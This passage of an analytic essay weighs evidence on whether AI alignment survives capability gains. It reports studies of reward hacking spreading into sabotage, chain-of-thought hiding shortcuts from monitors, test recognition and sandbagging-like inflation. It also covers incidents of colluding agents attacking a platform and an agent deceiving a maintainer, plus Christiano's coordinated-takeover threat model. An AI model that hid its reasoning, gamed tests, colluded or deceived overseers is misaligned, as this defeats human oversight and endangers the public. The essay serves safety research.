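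In those experiments, the researchers chose the bad examples on purpose. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied how ordinary training could have the same effect. They first taught a model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training.

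The model learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious people and reason about malicious goals. As a programming agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but the malice did not spread to other tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is the sort of character that breaks rules, and permission removes that implication. The permission may have to come at the right time. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites later work in which training on documents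 that described cheating as acceptable did not stop the malice from spreading once a model had learned to cheat.

The Anthropic study is closer to Soares's scenario than the coin game is, because training meant to improve the model's programming also damaged its alignment. But the damage came from tasks that rewarded cheating, not from the model's greater skill. In a sharp left turn, Soares expects the gain in capability itself to undo the alignment, which would be harder to prevent.

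### Good lessons that spread

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried the reverse of emergent misalignment. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, such as honesty, caution about risks and openness to correction, and wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. For comparison, they trained another model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

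The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built alignment tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter version, the extra conversations were all about health, and the resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

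The researchers also tried to make the model behave worse by training it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behavior got worse, but less than the comparison model's did.

Soares says no force pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers prefer. These models do seem to show a weak force of this kind, since rewarding good behaviour in one field improved it in others. The force may come from the characters in human writing, in which case it might fade as AI systems rely less on that writing. The experiment also compared models of about the same capability, so it doesn't show whether the good behaviour would survive a large gain in capability.

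### Shortcuts the model stopped mentioning

Developers read a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to check whether the model is cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning too. They cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its chain of thought.

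*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at first, and that number rose in proportion to the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, reaching 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them in its reasoning, down from 89, and left out 46, up from about 11. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the behaviour got worse.

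Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant there. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, but the run was small and produced no public model. OpenAI had a similar accident and concluded that it probably had no substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* accepted most of this, saying that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident would otherwise have caused.

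The Google run shows one way the false sense of security that Soares predicts could arise. Training that penalized what developers could see was enough, without a plot or a leap in capabilities. But Google noticed the problem because it checked the model's solutions as well as its reasoning, and developers can still do this with current systems.

### Better scores in newer models

Most trends in measured alignment are encouraging. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (early 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that alignment is still improving, even though AI has arguably passed the point where people can supervise it reliably at scale. He had feared that alignment would level off at that point because human feedback would no longer be good enough. It hasn't, partly because models show little scheming or collusion, so developers can use some models to monitor others.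 Barak calls this perhaps the best news so far, but warns that if models did start to scheme, developers would struggle even to measure their alignment.

On a test of beneficial traits that they developed, Jagadeesh and colleagues found steady improvement from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and then GPT-5.5 Thinking. Corrigibility, the trait Soares most expects to fail, was still a relative weakness of recent models. Model rankings on different alignment tests were also only weakly correlated, so improvement on one test is weak evidence of improvement on others. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings.

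Reward hacking has become less common too. *Reward Hacking* summarizes results from a 2026 system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave its models impossible tasks, which they could appear to complete only by cheating, and sometimes told them not to cheat.

| Impossible task | Instruction not to cheat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
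| Programming | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model, Mythos Preview, cheated less in every case. It also responded much better to the instruction not to cheat, which seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat slightly more on the computer tasks. Even with that instruction, Mythos Preview cheated on a fifth of the programming tasks, which would be a dangerous rate for a system in charge of anything important.

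Sometimes better capabilities directly improve alignment. For example, a model with good intentions can still break a rule it has forgotten, so a better memory can help it comply. In a passage quoted in *generichousewife b's shortform*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had trouble remembering instructions during long tasks, and that they stayed aligned for longer after it trained them to remember better.

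Some optimists conclude that alignment is proving tractable. Before about 2022, nobody knew how to make a computer understand the spirit of a request made in ordinary language. Developers can now write principles in English and train a model to follow them, and it usually does. Optimists add that models' written reasoning hasn't shown them plotting to take over the world, and that models have been too unsophisticated to hide such a plan there. They ask why a slightly better model would suddenly start having such thoughts.

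This argument depends on the reasoning being informative, and the Google accident shows how that can change. Some models may also have more control over what they write in their reasoning than their developers realize. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers. Khursheed and colleagues note that the agents did this despite acknowledging in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

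Models may also score well because they recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Suppose a model would misbehave 20% of the time in real use but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a quarter of the tests, developers will measure a rate of 15%. If a newer model with the same tendencies recognizes three-quarters of them, the measured rate will fall to 5%, even though behaviour in real use hasn't changed. There is no evidence that this effect explains the whole improvement, but it is a reason to trust the trend less as models get better at recognizing tests.

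### The charge that the claim is unfalsifiable

Soares expected people to cite results like these against him. In a footnote to his 2022 essay, he wrote that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that he saw no reason to think an enhanced chimpanzee would be more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness. He is likewise not reassured by a model's good answers to moral questions.

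He also asked himself whether this made his view unfalsifiable. He answered that he was saying in advance which results he would not count, rather than making excuses afterwards. That is better practice, but it doesn't make the view easier to test. The one result he says would obviously convince him is a full superintelligence that never went through a sharp left turn, and he admits that this would come too late to be useful.

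Byrnes goes further and argues that experiments on models from before the turn can't show what will happen to an AI's motives afterwards. In his view, LLMs improve only because people give them more layers, better data and new training methods, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help.

The natural reply is that if good results can't count as evidence against a sharp left turn, bad results can't count as evidence for one. If a good result on some alignment test is equally likely whether or not a turn is coming, then so is a bad result, because the two probabilities add up to 1, and neither result should change anyone's mind. People who dismiss the improved scores because they come from weak systems therefore can't use the coin game or Anthropic's saboteur as signs of a coming turn. Byrnes can accept this, since he doesn't base his case on the behaviour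 of current models. It is a bigger problem for anyone who treats every new failure as confirmation but dismisses the successes.

Good and bad test results don't have to be equally strong evidence. Suppose someone who expects a sharp left turn gives a 90% chance that a particular test will go well, someone who doesn't gives 98%, and an observer thinks each view is equally likely to be right. A good result would lower the observer's belief in a turn from 50% to about 48%, while a bad one would raise it to about 83%. So it can be reasonable to react much more strongly to a failure than to a success, but not to ignore the successes, because ten independent good results would lower the belief from 50% to about 30%.

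These numbers are only illustrative, and the two sides would probably make very similar predictions for most of the experiments so far. A better test would measure something they disagree about, such as what happens to alignment when capabilities improve.

### Pope's interference test

Pope proposed a test of this kind in 2023. A researcher picks one of his eight alignment techniques and one of his eleven capability advances at random, applies both to a model, and checks whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He thought people could start immediately, because both lists contained only methods that already existed.

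A careful version needs four models: one with neither method, one with the alignment technique, one with the capability advance and one with both. If *a* is a model's score on an alignment test, the loss is:

loss = (*a*<sub>technique</sub> − *a*<sub>neither</sub>) − (*a*<sub>both</sub> − *a*<sub>advance</sub>)

Suppose the model scores 50 with neither the technique nor the advance, and 80 with the technique alone. It scores 40 with the advance alone and 70 with both. The technique adds 30 points in each case, so the loss is zero, even though the advance made alignment worse overall. A researcher who compared only the two models with the technique would see scores of 80 and 70 and might wrongly conclude that the technique had stopped working. If the model with both had scored 45, the technique would have added only 5 points, and the loss would be 25.

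In July 2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* still called it an important next question whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. This matters in practice because developers often teach good behaviour first and improve reasoning afterwards. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that changes to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, have a large effect on the safety of Google's models.

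OpenAI ran an experiment close to Pope's test. It built on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems behaved better themselves, and that the effect lasted through later fine-tuning. OpenAI tested whether the effect would also survive the training that makes a model good at reasoning. It made three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems made good choices, another on the same number in which they made bad choices, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

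On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good examples scored about the same as those trained on bad examples in all but two cases, and in one of those the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. But on every chat test except one about blackmail, alignment improved during the reasoning training.

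These results don't clearly favour either side. The alignment technique had little effect in realistic situations after the capability training, as Soares would expect. But the capability training itself seems to have improved behaviour, which he would not have predicted. The researchers tried only one kind of document and suspect they may have used too few. They also couldn't rule out that some training had made the models better at noticing tests.

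At least one result is more favourable. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training against scheming became only slightly less effective after further reinforcement learning for capabilities. This is what Pope predicted, though the experiment tested only one technique and one kind of advance.

### When later training pulls the other way

Later training can also reward something that conflicts with a model's alignment. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this by giving a model the imaginary job of choosing ships for trading voyages. They first trained the model on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, even when this cost more. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end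 in the platform game.

After training, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter conflicted with profit. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, this fell to 13%. Both versions knew the charter and endorsed it about equally in conversation, so a developer who only talked to them would not have known which was more likely to follow it.

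Baines and colleagues also trained a model to seek profit, and 2% of examples favouring the charter reduced its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. Developers can use a few well-chosen examples to weaken a bad motive as well as a good one, provided that they know which situations separate the two. The researchers caution that AI companies may use better methods than theirs. Their experiment also tested conflicting lessons rather than a gain in capability.

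Khursheed and colleagues tested a much stronger conflict. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The model without constitution training gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests at first and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the model without one.

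The constitution did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance by calling an improvised knife "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the constitution did not stop the models from learning to cheat, and automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble the programming ones.

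This counts against the hope that an AI's good character will resist bad incentives. It is weaker evidence for a sharp left turn, because the researchers deliberately rewarded the behaviour they got, whereas in Soares's scenario an AI could resist shutdown without anyone having rewarded it for doing so.

Pope's main worry was that models would train on their own output and drift. Consistency training, which teaches a model to behave more consistently without labelled examples, raises a related problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that it reduced some fragile failures, such as reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially flattery. The experiments did not include scheming, which is probably also a coherent failure, according to the paper. If so, consistency training could make a model look better on many tests while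 strengthening its most dangerous fault.

### Repairing alignment after a gain

Alignment may not have to persist through every advance in capabilities if developers can restore it afterwards, as Christiano expects them to. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and brought the early version's alignment scores close to those of the finished Opus 4.8.

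This result is encouraging if the transition is gradual, because each generation of AI could help align the next. But the researchers already knew which failures they wanted to fix and how to measure them. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general capabilities index. A system that was suddenly far more capable than its predecessor might have failures that nobody had thought to measure, and might resist a weaker system's attempts to fix them.

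None of these experiments adds the kind of learning that Byrnes worries about, but a version of Pope's test could. Developers could give two agents the same alignment training and then let them work for several weeks. One would keep everything it learned, and the other would lose its memory every night. If the first agent became less aligned as its knowledge grew while the second didn't change, that would be direct evidence for what Soares and Byrnes fear, and it would come from a system still weak enough to switch off. If both agents stayed aligned, the case for a sharp left turn would be weaker, especially if the first agent had taught itself a lot.

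## Which gradual failure stories survive the objection

Soares claims in his objection that capabilities will jump and that alignment won't carry over. Either claim could come true without the other, so there are four possible worlds, each with its own kind of failure.

| | Alignment carries over | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities rise smoothly | AI systems do what their owners intend, but people can still lose influence as AI replaces them (*Gradual Disempowerment*) | Many deployed systems chase the wrong targets (Christiano's Part I) or turn on people together (Part II) |
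| Capabilities jump | A fast takeoff without a sharp left turn, in which whoever controls the leading system could dominate everyone else | The sharp left turn |

The full objection applies only in the bottom-right cell. In the bottom-left cell, a jump in capabilities would still leave too little time for a slow decline, but any disaster would come from what the system's owners wanted. In the top-right cell, AI could still cause a catastrophe without ever jumping ahead of its earlier trend.

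Suppose someone gives a jump in capabilities a 30% chance and thinks alignment would fail in 60% of the worlds with a jump and 20% of the worlds without one. The chance of a sharp left turn is then 18%, and the chance that alignment fails without a jump is 14%. If this person became convinced that capabilities never jump, their total chance of alignment failure would drop only from 32% to 20%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who gives the top-right cell much weight will get a similar result.

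### Two stories that need time

"Gradual Disempowerment" by Kulveit and colleagues describes a failure that doesn't require any AI system to disobey, so it survives the objection that alignment will break down as capabilities jump. The jump itself still matters, because economies and states need years to stop depending on people. A jump would cut that process short, though it wouldn't undo the changes that had already happened. Those changes could make a later sharp left turn more dangerous, because if AI already ran most companies and ministries when one system pulled ahead, fewer people would be in a position to notice or resist.

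Christiano's Part I is harder to place in the table because its classification depends on whose intentions count. An automated company that manipulates its customers may be doing exactly what its shareholders want. But in *What failure looks like*, the shareholders eventually lose out too. When they try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Those advisers are misaligned by any standard, although their alignment never broke down at a particular moment. Part I already assumes a version of the claim that alignment fails, so it survives that part of the objection. But like the story of Kulveit and colleagues, it needs a long period without a jump.

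### A sudden collapse without a sudden gain

Part II already has the kind of abrupt ending that the objection seems to propose instead of gradual failure. Its systems stop cooperating because their incentives change, and no single system has to become much more capable.

Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, explains how this could happen. He imagines a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring, so people rely on them to keep each other in check. One badly behaved system is not usually a problem, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. But the arrangement becomes dangerous if all the most capable systems share a flaw, such as caring about getting a high reward by any means. As long as a takeover would fail, each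 of them does best by behaving well. Once they could succeed by acting together, each does best by joining in if it expects the others to join too.

The change could be abrupt. Suppose each system values a successful takeover at 10 points, a failed one at −90, and carrying on as normal at zero. If *p* is the chance of success, joining a takeover is worthwhile only when 10*p* is greater than 90(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 90%. Over several years, *p* might rise from 40% to 89% as people hand over more work, and nobody would see any change in behaviour. At 91%, every system with these values would have a reason to join a takeover.

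Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, where people's willingness to take part depends on what they expect others to do. A war could start a revolt by making it harder for humans to detect and respond to problems. A few systems might also begin to misbehave, making a loss of control look more likely and leading others to join. The easier a takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start a revolt. He calls these outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, and expects clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem is real.

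People might see the danger and still be unable to reverse course. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once humans have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", it would be too late, because AIs that didn't want humans to take the work back would be doing nearly everything in the world.

In 2022, Christiano thought there was a good chance of an abrupt AI coup but rejected the prediction that AI capabilities would jump sharply. These views are compatible because a coup is a change in who obeys whom, which can happen overnight even if neither side's strength has changed much. Control could therefore be lost suddenly despite evidence of smooth progress, and this wouldn't prove that Soares was right about capabilities.

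Krakovna reached a related conclusion when she later revisited the numbered claims. In a more widely held account of AI catastrophe, an AI learns a harmful goal, hides it and eventually seeks power. She thinks this account depends on claim 1, that capabilities generalize far, and claim 3, that humans fail to intervene. It doesn't require capabilities to generalize suddenly or in every field at once. It also doesn't require the strong form of claim 2, in which earlier alignment techniques stop working and only qualitatively different ones will work. The techniques only have to miss something, such as deceptive reasoning inside the model.

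### What people can learn before the first critical try

Both the sharp left turn and the more common account include claim 3, so a lot depends on whether people could notice a problem and correct it in time. Yudkowsky stresses that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", the first time a system is capable enough for its failure to kill everyone.

Christiano agrees with this in his 2022 list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses it with the claim that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he thinks nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system. In his view, this makes alignment much harder for institutions but not so much harder scientifically.

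Those early lessons are more useful if capabilities grow smoothly, because developers can then run their last safe tests on a system only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one. After a jump, the most recent lessons would come from a much weaker system that perhaps worked differently. Yudkowsky's warning is therefore strongest in the bottom row of the table. It still partly applies in the top row, because Part II's systems have a reason to behave well until a takeover could succeed, however gradually their capabilities grew.

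An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from a failure. In his FAR.AI talk, Christiano imagines an AI that ruins the server it is running on and then gets a low reward from a human. Training might teach the AI not to do such things, or to make sure that nobody finds out and lowers its reward. Either policy would avoid the punishment, and he doesn't know which one gradient descent would produce. An AI that learned the second might avoid small offences and wait for a chance to do something too big for humans to correct.

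This is a problem for gradual failure stories, which depend on small failures to warn people about large ones. If developers add every failure to the training data as an example of what not to do, they may remove the warnings without removing the danger. Christiano hoped developers would treat serious failures as evidence about their training methods, not merely as mistakes to train away. But he wasn't confident that people would react strongly. He guessed that even if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, its developers would keep building language models.

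### Aligning a system before the transition

In the second part of their series, Krakovna and colleagues ask how developers could get a system through a sharp left turn if one happened. In the plan they consider most promising, developers first find a model that has good goals and can reason about them. The model then preserves those goals itself, with some help from humans, while its capabilities leap.

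In the first step, a model should have good goals before it understands its own situation, because a model that learns about its training while it has bad goals has a reason to hide them. Developers would keep checking the model and would start again if they found bad goals, early signs of deception, or an approaching leap in capabilities before the model was aligned. They would train it to understand its situation only after they had found good goals in it.

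This may not work, since there could be far more ways for a model to be deceptive than to be aligned. Methods for examining a model's internals are also much better at revealing small details than goals. And a developer who knows that a leap is coming may not know when, or what the model's goals are.

The second step relies on any system's incentive to protect its current goals. The system also has to be good enough at protecting them, and Krakovna and colleagues think that some of the necessary skill could develop early. Many people who aren't especially good at planning can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. Similarly, an AI might foresee that a new way of thinking would change its goals for the worse, and decide not to adopt it. But if claim 1a is true and all the AI's abilities arrive together, it won't be able to reflect on its goals until the turn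 has begun.

Christiano suggests treating such an AI like future generations of humans. It may discover ways of thinking that create new alignment problems, which people today can't solve in advance. They can only prepare the AI to recognize those problems and want to solve them.

One commenter thought the plan missed the main danger. An AI could preserve its goals perfectly and still stop doing what people want, because its goals never quite matched theirs and the difference mattered only once it became more capable. Krakovna replied that an AI that really wanted to help would ask for feedback when a new situation made its goals unclear. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers have already made the AI want to help, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Another commenter concluded that humans would have to do most of the alignment work before any sharp left turn. They would need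 to do much of the same work to prevent Part II.

### The Hugging Face attack as an early warning

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

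This looks a lot like the early warning that gradual stories predict. It was a real failure that did limited damage, and people could investigate it afterwards. It also involved hundreds of systems acting together, as Part II requires, and their interest in their scores fits the flaw Christiano described in his talk. The failure weakens the reassurance from Boaz Barak's observation earlier in the year that models showed little scheming or collusion.

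The resemblance to Part II has limits. All the agents belonged to one company and were working on one evaluation, whereas Part II is about systems spread throughout the economy. Finding out how a test is scored is also a much smaller goal than controlling a country. The agents may have joined in because they were so similar, in which case systems from rival companies might cooperate less readily.

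An agent based on Claude, a model from another company, Anthropic, showed a sign of similar behaviour. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano described a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which the agent published malicious code. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent treated the human maintainer as an obstacle. It hid what it had done and invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. This is closer to the second lesson in Christiano's server example, because the agent reacted to human oversight by trying to deceive the overseer.

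Neither incident is strong evidence about whether capabilities will jump. Someone who expects gradual failure would predict incidents like these, and Soares could too, because he thinks the alignment of current systems is shallow. A public attack by hundreds of agents fits Christiano's view better than Soares's, since Soares expects measures of alignment to improve before the turn, but a single incident can occur while average scores are still improving. The two incidents are better evidence for the right-hand column of the table than for either row.

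Whether the July attack works as a warning depends on what people do about it. People seem to have noticed it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and in November California sued the company for building AI without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. But if OpenAI responds mainly by training its agents not to repeat this particular attack, it will face the problem Christiano described, and a lack of further attacks won't show whether the agents have become safer or more careful.

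Christiano himself took such events as a serious sign. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano's first lecture covered the Hugging Face attack, and that he told the audience the field had produced "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad".

### Which mechanism Christiano now fears

He opened that lecture by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and be in charge of what happens on Earth, as humans are today. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said that anyone who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

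Christiano, the person best known for gradual failure stories, gives a different mechanism from Yudkowsky's, even though he sounds like a convert to Yudkowsky's view. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, September 2026) describes two developments that would be dangerous together.

The first is automated AI research. When AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, each improvement provides more and better researchers to find the next one. Christiano thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If the loop is that strong, six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, nearly a decade ago. He expects this would produce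 superintelligence.

The second is that companies use reinforcement learning to train their agents to maximize reward. This could motivate agents to resist human control, seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility.

The first development is recursive self-improvement, and the second is a form of the reward hacking already in his talk. Neither requires a discontinuity, since the continuous improvement Christiano expected in 2021 could still take only months. He also traces the misalignment to how companies train AI now, and his account doesn't depend on a leap in capabilities undoing alignment that had worked until then. But he thinks such a leap would make matters worse, because alignment would become technically harder just as the stakes rose.

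Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, reports that Christiano now thinks humans could have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Such a system wouldn't have to spend years making itself useful to companies and governments first, so his warning fits the caveat in his 2019 essay, about a fast takeoff inside one AI laboratory, better than it fits Part II. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

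His estimates rose quickly that autumn. In September, he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. By mid-November, he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless development slowed. If an AI would have to be superintelligent to take over that soon, his figures for a race imply that superintelligence would escape control well over 30% of the time.

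Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the evidence that changed his mind included hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. These results are only limited evidence of a coming takeover, because a takeover would require skills, such as misleading governments, that are much harder to check than a proof. AI research falls in between, since a researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but less easily whether it makes the model more trustworthy.

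In his later lectures, Christiano focused on the problem in claim 3. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He pointed out that AI systems already notice some tests and adjust their behaviour. A hostile system could recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between governments and companies. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

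Responding also takes a long time. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because otherwise a rival could steal the methods and race ahead while the careful company slowed down. He estimates that fixing security would take at least several months and possibly a year. The explosion he fears could be over within six months of full automation. If both estimates are right, companies that wait for an unmistakable sign before starting could finish too late, even though the process was continuous.

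He has no complete solution for alignment either. According to Patel, he thinks that better ways of grading AI systems will help for the next few generations, but that no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the explosion. This resembles the plan that Krakovna and colleagues considered and has the same weakness, which is that the systems doing the work would already have to be aiming for the right result.

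Christiano advises slowing down now, while people still can. If companies and governments followed this advice, the world would move toward the top row of the table, and people would have more time to learn from incidents like the one in July. AI would also have more years to spread through companies, ministries and armies, which the gradual failure stories require.
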